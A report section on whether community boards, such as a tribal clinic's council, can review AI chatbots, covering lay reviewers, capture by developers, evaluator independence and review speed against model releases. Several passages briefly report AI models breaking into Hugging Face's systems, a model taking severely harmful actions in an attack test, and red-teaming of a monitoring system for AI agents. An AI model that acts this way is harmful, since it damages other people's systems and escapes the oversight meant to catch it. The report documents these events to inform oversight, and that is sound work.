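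Nations can also share the expense or get outside help. *Research ethics and indigenous communities* describes how a group of tribes in the Rocky Mountains and Great Plains developed a joint review board. *Fostering Social Determinants of Health Transdisciplinary Research* reports that a regional research centre chose the Turtle Mountain Band as a partner in 2013 and helped it pass a research law and set up a review board. Of the 23 tribes in that centre's region, 15 had become partners or applied to.

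German employers must pay for an expert when their works council has to assess AI. Before the law changed, a council that wanted an outside expert on software had to consider whether the firm's own specialists could answer its questions. The law now treats an outside expert as necessary for AI, but the council still has to agree with the employer on who the expert is, what the work covers and how much it costs. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, proposes reforming the rule.

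If the tribal clinic's purchase agreement had a similar clause, the developer would pay for the statistician who told the council that 100 questions were too few. The same expert could serve several clinics that use the same model, which would be much cheaper than 25 staff.

### Lay reviewers and scientific proposals

To test whether lay people can judge technical work, research funders have let them score grant proposals alongside scientists. This evidence comes from medicine and concerns research plans rather than test results.

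The US Army's breast cancer research programme put survivors with advocacy experience on its review panels as voting members. *Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review* analysed the scores that 85 of these "consumers" and 638 scientists gave 2,190 proposals from the 1995 funding year, on a scale from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (acceptable). Each of the 42 panels had, on average, about two consumers and fifteen scientists. If both consumers on a typical panel scored a proposal a whole point better than the scientists, the panel's average would improve by only about 0.12. With so few votes, consumers could change many scores only by persuading the scientists. Reviewing earlier work of this kind, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research*, note that scientists and patients were generally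 positive even where consumers had a limited effect on final scores.

The programme has continued to include consumers. CDMRP, the office that runs it, reports that advocates sat on the panel that recommended awards in January 2026. CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels* describes pairing a newcomer with someone who had served before.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of research that compares treatments, gives lay people a larger share of the votes. In its first round, in November 2012, 363 scientists scored 480 applications. Then 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders, such as clinicians and insurers, scored the applications that went forward, met to discuss them, and scored them again. *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014)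 reports that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' original top 25.

Patients may have caused some of those twelve changes, but the second stage also involved different scientists, and discussion among scientists alone can change minds. To separate these effects, PCORI would have needed a comparison panel without patients.

*Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, looked at 1,312 later applications. Before discussion, scientists gave an average score of 4.9 on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), while patients and stakeholders both gave 4.2. All three groups changed their scores for more than half of the applications they discussed, and their scores ended up closer together. The scientists' ratings of technical merit best predicted every group's final scores, including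 the patients'.

Patients on a mixed panel don't seem to override technical judgement. They may have learned from the scientists or deferred to them, and the scores don't show which. One patient told PCORI that technical merit had to come first because money spent on a study that can't work is wasted, which sounds more like reasoning than deference. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders in a survey with 925 responses complained that scientists dominated the discussion. About 20 reviewers commented that the lay members lacked technical expertise, and a third of those reviewers were patients or stakeholders themselves. The survey was voluntary and PCORI's staff ran it, so people who disliked the process may not have responded.

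Scientists and patients did care about different things. In PCORI (2013), 88% of scientists said rigorous methods were very important to their scores, compared with 51% of patients. For patient-centredness, the figures were 71% and 83%. A panel of only patients might therefore let weak methods through. PCORI partly allowed for this by requiring scientists to score all five of its criteria, while patients were required to score only three, and technical merit was not among them.

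These studies measured scores and funding rather than whether the chosen research turned out well. Patients also had no veto, because PCORI's governors made the final decisions.

### Experts test and the community decides

These examples suggest several ways to divide the work on AI.

| Design | Precedent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and lay members score everything together | PCORI's panels | Lay members may follow the experts on questions where they know more |
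| Experts review first, then the community chooses from what they approve | A community committee in Wisconsin | The community can't fix a test that measured the wrong thing |
| The community's own staff review the evidence and its leaders decide | Southcentral Foundation | Few communities can afford the staff |
| The community calls in an expert when it needs one | The Navajo board, German works councils | Members have to recognise when they need help |
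| The community sets the criteria, experts test against them, and the community decides | No complete example among these bodies | Criteria may be impossible or too expensive to test |

The University of Wisconsin–Madison gave community members intensive training in peer review, then asked them to review proposals that experts had already reviewed. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that nine projects got funding that they would not have received under the usual method. The programme led to six outside grants and seven published articles, so the community's choices were not obviously bad science. The army programme also has two stages. According to the National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997), reviewers first judge scientific merit, and a second group then decides what to fund based on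 the programme's aims.

For AI, it would be better to involve the community before the test as well as after it. Suppose the clinic's patients decide they will accept no more than one wrong dose in 1,000. A statistician tells them that proving this would take about 3,000 questions with no mistakes, and a pharmacist says that checking so many answers would take weeks. The patients could pay for that test, accept a higher error rate, or not let the chatbot answer questions about doses. Experts supply the numbers, but each choice trades money or convenience against safety, and the patients would bear the consequences.

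The designers of the American system for allocating kidneys had to make a similar choice. According to Stanford HAI, the non-profit that runs the transplant system began rewriting its algorithm in 2003 and held several public debates. Early versions aimed mostly to maximise the years of life recipients would gain. Statisticians can estimate those years, but that doesn't settle whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old who would probably live longer with it or a 60-year-old who has waited longer. Data & Society describes the case as one of the few real examples of public deliberation over the design of a morally important algorithm. The new system started in December 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning.

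Citizens' juries on AI also suggest that lay people can make reasoned trade-offs between technical properties without knowing how to build the systems. When jurors had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could explain their decisions, they preferred accuracy in health care. Outside health care, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

### Evidence that the board cannot see

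All of these arrangements require someone on the community's side to see the evidence, and developers have both good and bad reasons to withhold it.

Trade secrets are probably the easier problem. Covington advises employers that they must give a works council all the documents it needs about introducing and using an AI tool, throughout the project, and that a court can enforce this duty. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) forbids council members from revealing business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential. The clinic's council could sign a similar confidentiality agreement with the developer. But an employer can hand over only the documents it has, and it may never have seen the developer's test results. A board bound to secrecy may also be unable to explain to the people it represents why it refused.

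A summary can misrepresent the evidence. The Chicago police summaries described some alleged sexual assaults as routine searches, and readers could discover this only by comparing the summaries with the complaints. A developer might similarly describe a dangerous dosing error as an "incomplete answer". The board's expert should at least be able to draw and read a random sample of the chatbot's answers, rather than rely on a sample chosen by the developer.

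Access rules can also prompt evasion. In a passage quoted in Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025), Matias and Price compare transparency to a race in which some people advance knowledge while others obstruct it and find ways around disclosure. If a contract entitles the board to every written test report, a developer might stop writing down the bad results. The board could then run some tests itself.

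A board can sometimes decide fairly without seeing all the evidence. Under Cancer Council NSW's *CCNSW Consumer Review Guidelines 2025* (2024), trained consumers score research proposals for the Australian cancer charity on five criteria that matter to consumers, without seeing the full scientific application or its scientific scores. This is reasonable because other people judge the science. Similarly, patients could decide whether the chatbot's tone was demeaning without knowing how the developer trained it, but they couldn't responsibly approve its advice on insulin without knowing how often that advice was wrong.

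For evidence of that kind, the council could adopt a rule that the chatbot doesn't give advice on doses until the developer shows the results to the council's expert.

The same rule would work badly for security-sensitive results. A transcript in which a model explains how to break into a hospital's network is dangerous in itself, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A developer shouldn't have to choose between showing it to a panel of volunteers and losing their approval. None of the boards described here has procedures for this kind of evidence. A board could have a specialist it trusts, with security clearance, read the results and report only a conclusion.

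The board would then be in the position that Lippmann thought suited the public. It could ask who ran the test, whether the model's safeguards were switched off, how long the testers spent and whether they were free to report a failure, but it could not check the answer to the most important question. Asking about the test in this way may be enough for a clinic deciding whether to trust a supplier, but it would be a weak basis for a binding decision on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

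## Could developers or local elites capture a community board?

A community board that relies on the developer for information, money or members may end up approving whatever the developer wants. This is called capture, when a body meant to protect one group comes to serve another, usually the party it oversees. Powerful people inside the community, such as the clinic manager who bought the chatbot, could also capture a board. There are no known cases involving a community board for AI, so the evidence comes mostly from patient groups, village development projects and a board that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its decisions.

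### Money, selection, information and dependence

Suppose the developer pays for the clinic board's meetings and its statistician. Even if the developer asks for nothing in return, members know the payments could stop and may decide not to look too hard for problems.

A developer that picks the board's members may not need to influence them, because it can choose people who already like the chatbot and let them vote sincerely. It can instead control what the members see, for instance by showing them 100 dosing questions that it knows the chatbot answers well.

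Dependence can capture a board more slowly. Suppose the clinic closes its night phone line once the chatbot is running. A year later the board finds dosing errors, but switching the chatbot off would leave patients with nobody to ask at night. A developer could create a similar dependence by bringing jobs, perhaps with a data centre on the nation's land.

Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts combines three of these risks. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that an outside reviewer must confirm that Meta is meeting its targets. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, though the department must consent to the choice. Every four months Meta sends summary data, and the reviewer repeats Meta's calculations. The reviewer has no special access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run test adverts, so it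 can catch an arithmetic error but has little chance of catching a false figure. There is no sign that the reviewer is biased, and an honest reviewer would have the same problem.

### Patient groups and drug companies

Patient groups are a useful comparison because they speak for people with a disease, and drug companies have a lot to gain from what the groups say. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 of the largest American groups. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. A current industry executive sat on the governing board of 36% of the groups and held a leadership position, such as chair, in 12%.

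Of the 59 groups that published donation amounts, at least 39% received $1 million or more a year from industry. Only 19% clearly got a tenth or more of their revenue from industry, but nearly half gave figures too vague to determine the share.

McCoy and colleagues counted ties to industry but did not measure their effects. A survey of patient-group leaders, reported in MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding*, comes a little closer. Of the 289 leaders who replied, mostly from much smaller groups, 67% reported some industry money. Only 8% said they felt pressure to conform to their donors' interests. That figure probably understates donors' influence, because leaders may not notice the pressure or want to admit it, and a group that a company funded because the two already agreed would feel none.

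The campaign for flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, shows how hard it can be to tell capture from agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve the drug in 2010 and 2013 because it judged the benefit too small to justify the side effects. In 2014 Even the Score, a coalition that included women's groups and had funding from the drug's maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, began accusing the agency of sexism. The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015, with a warning about drinking alcohol. Within days, another company agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion.

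Some women really did want the drug, and Sprout had also given the FDA new data, so we can't tell how much its campaign mattered. A group's silence may be better evidence of capture than its support. McCoy and colleagues mention the concern that industry-funded groups say nothing about drug-price reforms that would help their members. A board that praised the clinic's chatbot every year but never questioned its price would deserve the same suspicion.

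### Capture from inside the community

Local elites are people whose wealth, education or connections give them unusual influence in a community. *Localizing Development*, a 2013 World Bank review by the economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao, drew on about 500 studies of projects that gave communities and local governments more control over things like roads, schools and wells. Participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and were more often men. Elites tended to take more of the benefits in places that were poor, remote or very unequal.

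These findings apply only partly to a Native nation, which has its own elections and laws, whereas many of the projects in the review relied on committees that villagers formed at an outside donor's request. An educated leader may also run a project well for everybody. But a nation that sets up an AI board will face the same difficulty in finding members, since the people most able to read a test report may already run the clinic.

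*Personal Experiences with Tribal IRBs, Hidden Hegemony of Researchers* (Henderson, 2018) describes something like this on tribal research boards. Henderson, an anthropologist and voting member of a federally recognised tribe with more than 30 years of research in Native communities, reports that these boards rarely include trained researchers, so staff of the tribe's health programme typically join them. If the clinic's AI board did the same, a nurse might have to judge a chatbot that her manager had chosen. Henderson adds that a board can disallow an article suggesting that tribal operations are serving the tribe's health poorly, which protects managers at least as much as patients.

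Henderson also describes how much influence researchers have over a board. Members with clinical degrees may know little about statistics or research design, and the board usually has to rely on what the applicant tells it about risk. A dishonest researcher could exploit this, though Henderson doesn't document a case of it. He is equally critical of boards that block research "as a symbol of new found power". Such a board would be serving its members' standing even if no outsider had corrupted it.

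More participation alone may not stop insiders from enriching themselves. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. When officials knew that government auditors would check the project, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the accounts made little difference on average.

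### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example of a company-funded body with binding powers. People can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and it can overrule the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) found no other ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice.

Meta's money passes through a trust, which initially received $130 million to cover six years. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the agreement of trustees, who serve fixed terms.

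The arrangement has left the Board free to criticise the company that funds it. In a statement of 20 October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) condemned "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's handling of elections. It cited the removal of activists' accounts before the US midterms, including the "No Kings" Instagram account, and restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. This is good evidence against the idea that whoever funds a board controls what it says.

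But Meta still decides how much money the Board gets. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying. Board staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. In May, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's work through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, gives the amount as $13 million. It is unclear whether Meta will fund the Board after 2028.

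The Board's binding power is also narrow. It covers particular posts, but on policy the Board can only advise. MediaPost reports that the Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. Meta could reach that respectable share by accepting the least demanding ones. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to measure how well its election work was going and to share the results. Four years later, by the Board's account, Meta still hadn't published such measures.

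A company can weaken a board by cutting its funding, without changing any votes. If the chatbot's developer promised to fund the clinic's board for three years, it could keep that promise and then offer only enough for one meeting a year.

### Is a binding decision worth more to buy?

A binding decision gives the developer a stronger motive for capture. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to the developer and the board intends to refuse it. If the board is advisory and its refusals stop a sale only one time in ten, changing its mind is worth at most $1 million. If the refusal is binding, changing it could be worth the whole $10 million. (These figures are invented.)

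On the other hand, a developer can simply ignore an advisory board, which costs even less than capturing it. Let *a* be the chance that the developer has captured an advisory board, *q* the chance that it obeys an honest refusal, and *c* the chance that it has captured a binding board. Assume that an honest board always recognises a dangerous model and that a captured one always approves it. The chance that the dangerous model reaches patients is

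$$\text{advisory: } 1-(1-a)\,q \qquad\qquad \text{binding: } c$$

If *a* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the model gets past the advisory board about 90% of the time. A binding board would protect patients less well only if the developer captured it more often than that. If *q* is 75%, roughly the share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta implemented, a binding board protects patients less well once *c* passes about 29%. A binding vote is therefore most useful against a developer that rarely takes advice. 75% is probably too high here, because obeying a refusal to allow a product costs a company more than following most policy recommendations.

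The calculation leaves out two risks of a binding board. Its approval carries more weight than an advisory board's, so if the developer has captured it, other clinics may drop their own checks. A rival company might also pay a binding board to refuse a good chatbot, but would gain much less from an advisory refusal.

Developers may want an advisory board's approval too, for publicity, but they can get it with very little effort. Ford Foundation guidance on technology vendors describes a start-up that cites community leaders' endorsements after a single conversation.

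There seem to be no comparisons of how often binding and advisory boards are captured, so *c* is a guess. A binding vote is worth more to anyone trying to capture the board, but this arithmetic still favors protecting the board over making it advisory.

### Developers' own tests and the evaluators they admit

Even a community board that is vulnerable to capture can improve on developers' tests of their own models, because in those tests the interested party is already the tester.

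| Who tests the model | Who pays | Who picks the testers | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | Often the developer, otherwise the evaluators' own funders | Usually the developer | The developer, on terms the two sides agree |
| A board set up by the clinic's council | The nation, or the developer under the purchase agreement | The council, the citizens or a lottery | The developer for its own tests, the board for any it runs |

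Kalkar and colleagues compare hired AI evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A developer could shop among communities in the same way and advertise its chatbot as "community-approved" once the most willing one said yes.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer may still need access to its models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to future ones. Yet METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and needs Anthropic's cooperation to do so, has publicly criticised the company. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the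 Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Dependence on access therefore doesn't silence every evaluator, but a published criticism doesn't show how many other findings evaluators toned down.

In 2026 the largest developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two visits. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

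According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, which does such work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight.

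These arrangements are mostly voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues note that an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire financially independent auditors every year from 2028, but only to assess catastrophic risks.

Evaluators with fewer resources depend on others for even more. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it had partial independence at most. This partly follows from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their example from Kenya still illustrates the dependence. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom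 led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

The clinic's board could easily end up in Kenya's position, writing good questions for someone else to run. But it would have one advantage over METR, because the council can refuse to buy the chatbot even if the developer doesn't cooperate.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

A compulsory levy would stop a developer from paying its evaluators directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose the evaluators and pay them from it. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest but couldn't pick a friendlier one. All four researchers belong to an AI evaluation foundation, and organisations like theirs might get work from the fund, so they have an interest in the proposal. Their plan also gives the full report to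 the company and only general findings and a public statement to communities, which wouldn't be enough for a board with a binding vote.

Strong evidence from outside AI supports separating auditors from the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some factories' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed payment, selection and checking together, so it doesn't show how well a levy would work alone. The results also may not apply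 to community members making judgements, because the experiment tested professional auditors taking measurements.

A single clinic can't impose a levy, but several tribal health systems could approximate one by adding the same fee to every purchase agreement and sending the money to a fund that no developer controlled.

Letting the community choose the members keeps the developer from choosing them, but Mansuri and Rao's findings suggest that the community will often choose people who already have influence. Drawing names by lot would give a quiet patient the same chance as the council chair's cousin. In a nation of 650 people, however, a lottery could still select the chair's relatives, and busy people may turn the job down. A lottery also wouldn't change the information members receive. The residents who judged the Red Cross's earthquake tool in Antakya would have watched the same animations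 however Nesta had picked them. None of the comparable bodies has tested a lottery, so the case for one here rests on this reasoning.

Fixed terms help if they stop the developer or the council from dismissing members over their votes. Similar protection at the Oversight Board may have made it easier for members to criticise Meta, though it couldn't prevent budget cuts. But with terms of two or three years, a community board would lose members soon after they had learned to read a test report. A temporary ban on working for the developer after leaving the board would prevent it from influencing members by promising them jobs straight after their terms.

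Published reasons make it easier to notice a board that always finds an excuse to approve. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar rule for evaluators inside companies. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. METR's review and the Oversight Board's statement are evidence that bodies that depend on a company can publish serious criticism, though the company may not act on it.

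Patient groups have tested disclosure of interests fairly thoroughly, and it works poorly when voluntary. McCoy and colleagues found that 88% of the groups published a list of donors, but only 5% gave exact amounts and 10% said what the money was for. The clinic's board could require every member to declare payments, shares, job offers and close relatives at the developer or in the clinic's management. A member with a conflict should also stay out of the vote, since declaring the conflict doesn't remove it.

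An appeal could correct a corrupt decision if patients as well as the developer can bring one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a panel with no part in the original evaluation hear appeals, and that a protected reserve in the fund pay for it. Without such funding, a developer with a legal department could wear out a volunteer board by appealing every refusal. No one has tried this proposal on AI yet, either.

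None of these safeguards does much about dependence on the chatbot. A board with honest members, its own money and full access to the evidence will still hesitate to switch off the only service that answers at night. The council could keep the phone line open or sign up a second supplier in advance, but either option costs money every year, even when the chatbot works well.

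## Could binding review keep pace with model releases?

Even an independent board may decide too late. Tribal boards and ordinary IRBs often take about two months to review a study, while Anthropic launched a new Claude model about every 25 days between February and November 2026. The review times come from health research, so applying them to AI is an inference.

### How long boards take

Hiratsuka and colleagues report that review at Southcentral Foundation takes two months on average from submission to approval, but a study usually needs more than one round. The study of genetics and quitting smoking needed eight months of review before work could begin. Southcentral took two months to approve the concept, the federal board took four months to review the protocol, and Southcentral then took two more. The whole process lasted 17 months because the team applied to the federal board nine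 months after Southcentral approved the concept. If both boards had reviewed the protocol at the same time, the review would have taken six months.

Even a simple study takes about six weeks to get a permit from the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, counting the members' two-week reading period and the month between verbal approval and the permit. Getting local resolutions takes additional time, and consulting an expert delays the decision until the next regular meeting.

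University review boards may not be any faster. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. The median approval time was 58 days at three campuses and 85 days at the other two, where many more trials needed three or more extra reviews, such as a biosafety review. Boards with heavier workloads were slower.

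The campuses' median review time fell from 103 days to 62 within the year, while the directors were getting monthly reports. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the study covered only trials that boards approved by the end of 2014. A trial submitted in September could count only if its review was quick. Caligiuri and colleagues also note that they measured the speed of reviews, not their quality.

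Researchers disagree about how much harm such delays do. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that slow ethics review kills people, and that the deaths of patients waiting for a drug go unnoticed, unlike injuries from experimental drugs. Many of Pearce's examples concern drug regulators rather than IRBs. For instance, drugs for rare diseases reached China a median of 1,004 days after the United States approved them, but this is weak evidence about ethics boards.

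In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) reports Min-Fu Tsan's objection that Pearce had no data showing that IRB review delays trials. Pearce replies by citing a multi-site study in which the median time from a kickoff call to a central board's approval was 216 days, though that figure probably includes the researchers' preparation time. The Real-Time IRB project is better evidence because it cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. This suggests that much of an ordinary review is avoidable waiting, though it doesn't show how many patients the waiting harmed.

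### How long outside testers get

Anthropic's *Release notes* list 11 model launches from February to October 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds a twelfth on 9 November. OpenAI also moved quickly, releasing GPT-5.5 in April. By September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* invited readers to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

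Outside testers often get only days with a model before its launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In April, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5.

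Some model tests have already been short. In 2025 METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5, and it later spent three weeks on GPT-5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. METR's tests may not be typical, since many developers don't disclose a testing period.

In September 2026, some testing before release stopped. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had held back a second model within a month. The US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. It dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. A community board would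 have even less power than the British government to insist on early access.

Experts with good access can also be slow. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR posted its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then, Anthropic had launched four more models. The reviews still had some value after those launches because they assessed the company's arguments about risk, but a review of one model's answers might have become worthless.

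### Two review times and twelve models

The table compares a two-month review with the eight months that Southcentral's smoking study needed, if the clinic's board receives each Claude model on the day Anthropic launches it. A model is "superseded" if Anthropic launched a newer version in the same line before the board could approve it. Haiku models are the smallest and cheapest, and Fable models are the most powerful ones available to the public.

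| Claude model | Launch in 2026 | Next version in its line | With a two-month review | With an eight-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 16 April | Approved, newest for 11 more days | Superseded |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 30 June | Approved, newest for 74 more days | Superseded |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 28 May | Superseded | Superseded |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 24 July | Superseded | Superseded |
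| Fable 5 | 9 June | 1 September | Approved, newest for 23 more days | Superseded |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 28 September | Approved, newest for 29 more days | Superseded |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 22 September | Superseded | Superseded |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 9 November | Approved, newest for 8 more days | Superseded |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | None yet | Approved, still newest | Still under review |
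| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | None yet | Approved, still newest | Still under review |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | None yet | Decision due 7 December | Still under review |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | None yet | Still under review | Still under review |

An eight-month review would have left all eight models that have a successor out of date before approval. If reviews took two months, three of the ten models whose reviews would be finished would have been out of date by approval, two of them by less than a week. Two months is the fairer estimate for a single decision about a chatbot, since the smoking study needed three separate approvals. The gaps between releases may also grow because Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models.

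The clinic can keep using a superseded model for some time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after launch. If the board had approved Opus 4.6 after an eight-month review, the clinic could have relied on it for at least four more months, compared with at least ten after a two-month review. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which leaves just enough time for a two-month review of the replacement. An eight-month review would have to start well before the notice arrived.

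A new model can be safer than the one it replaces. Anthropic replayed a scenario from a British test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. According to eWeek, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of the runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. Still, a board that kept a customer on the older, approved version could be leaving that customer with the more dangerous model.

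If the board could instead block Anthropic's general release, no model would be superseded while it waited, because its successors would be waiting too. Everyone would get each model two or eight months later. With an eight-month review, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would be the only two of these 12 models on the market in early December. The board would also have had ten models under review on 1 October, compared with three if each review took two months.

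### What waiting costs

Whether the clinic should wait depends partly on how likely the chatbot is to have a serious fault. Let *p* be that chance. Suppose a sound chatbot helps *B* patients a month and a faulty one harms *H* patients a month for *M* months before anyone notices. If a review takes *T* months and always finds the fault, it does more good than harm when

$$p\,H\,M > (1-p)\,B\,T$$

In an invented example, a clinic's chatbot helps ten patients a month who would otherwise get no advice at night if it is sound, and harms 30 a month for six months if it is faulty. A two-month review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%, and an eight-month review if it is above 31%. If the clinic could discover the fault and switch the chatbot off within a month, those thresholds would rise to 40% and 73%. Good monitoring therefore reduces the need for a long review. But the example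 gives equal weight to helping one patient and harming another, which is wrong if the help is a quick answer and the harm is a fatal dose.

Waiting also does less good when others don't wait. The clinic's patients could use the newest model on their phones while the board was still reviewing it. If only one developer had to wait for a board, its customers could go to a rival. After the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, the newsletter Smol AI reported that software builders were combining several models instead of relying on one. The objection that others won't wait is weaker against a clinic's own review, because the clinic is responsible for what it offers patients, whatever they use at home.

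Frequent releases are hard on the board as well. *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards* reports the same problem at research ethics committees in Addis Ababa, where members do the work on top of other jobs and some researchers want approval the day after they apply. If the clinic's board met monthly and reviewed every Claude launch, it would have had more than one model to review per meeting from a single developer. Members who can't keep up may begin approving models they haven't properly examined, which would be worse than openly reviewing fewer of them.

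### Deciding before the next model arrives

The board could save time by agreeing on the tests and pass marks in advance. Software could put the 3,000 dosing questions from the earlier example to a new model in an afternoon and compare its answers with a pharmacist's key. The pharmacist would read only the doubtful answers. The board would still decide what counted as a pass, but once instead of 12 times a year.

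With fixed tests, reviewers lose the chance to notice something unexpected. The tests also become less reliable if the developer trains a model on the questions. Anthropic keeps users' questions to Fable 5 for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test questions for this reason. The clinic could write new questions for each version, which takes time, or get the developer to promise not to train on them, which is hard to verify.

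Another way to reduce the work is to hold a full review only when a model has changed enough. Medical boards already do something similar. The central IRB of StrokeNet, an American network for stroke trials, reviews riskier studies at a full meeting but can use a quicker procedure for those with minimal risk. Southcentral's contract requires new approval for any significant change to a study.

For AI, someone has to define a significant change. Version names are a poor guide, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It would be better to measure the model's behaviour by rerunning the board's old questions. The board could call a meeting if, say, more than 1% of the answers about doses changed in a way that mattered. It should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed, because otherwise ten small changes could add up to a large one without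 triggering a meeting. A change the questions don't cover would still get through without review.

Approving a use instead of a version would avoid most of the timing problem. The board could give the chatbot one year's approval to book appointments with any model that passes its tests, and require separate approval before it advises on doses. Navajo research permits, which also last a year, offer a precedent. All 12 launches would have fallen within a single one-year permit. But the board would be approving models that didn't yet exist, and a new one might book appointments well but also give patients unrequested advice about their medicines.

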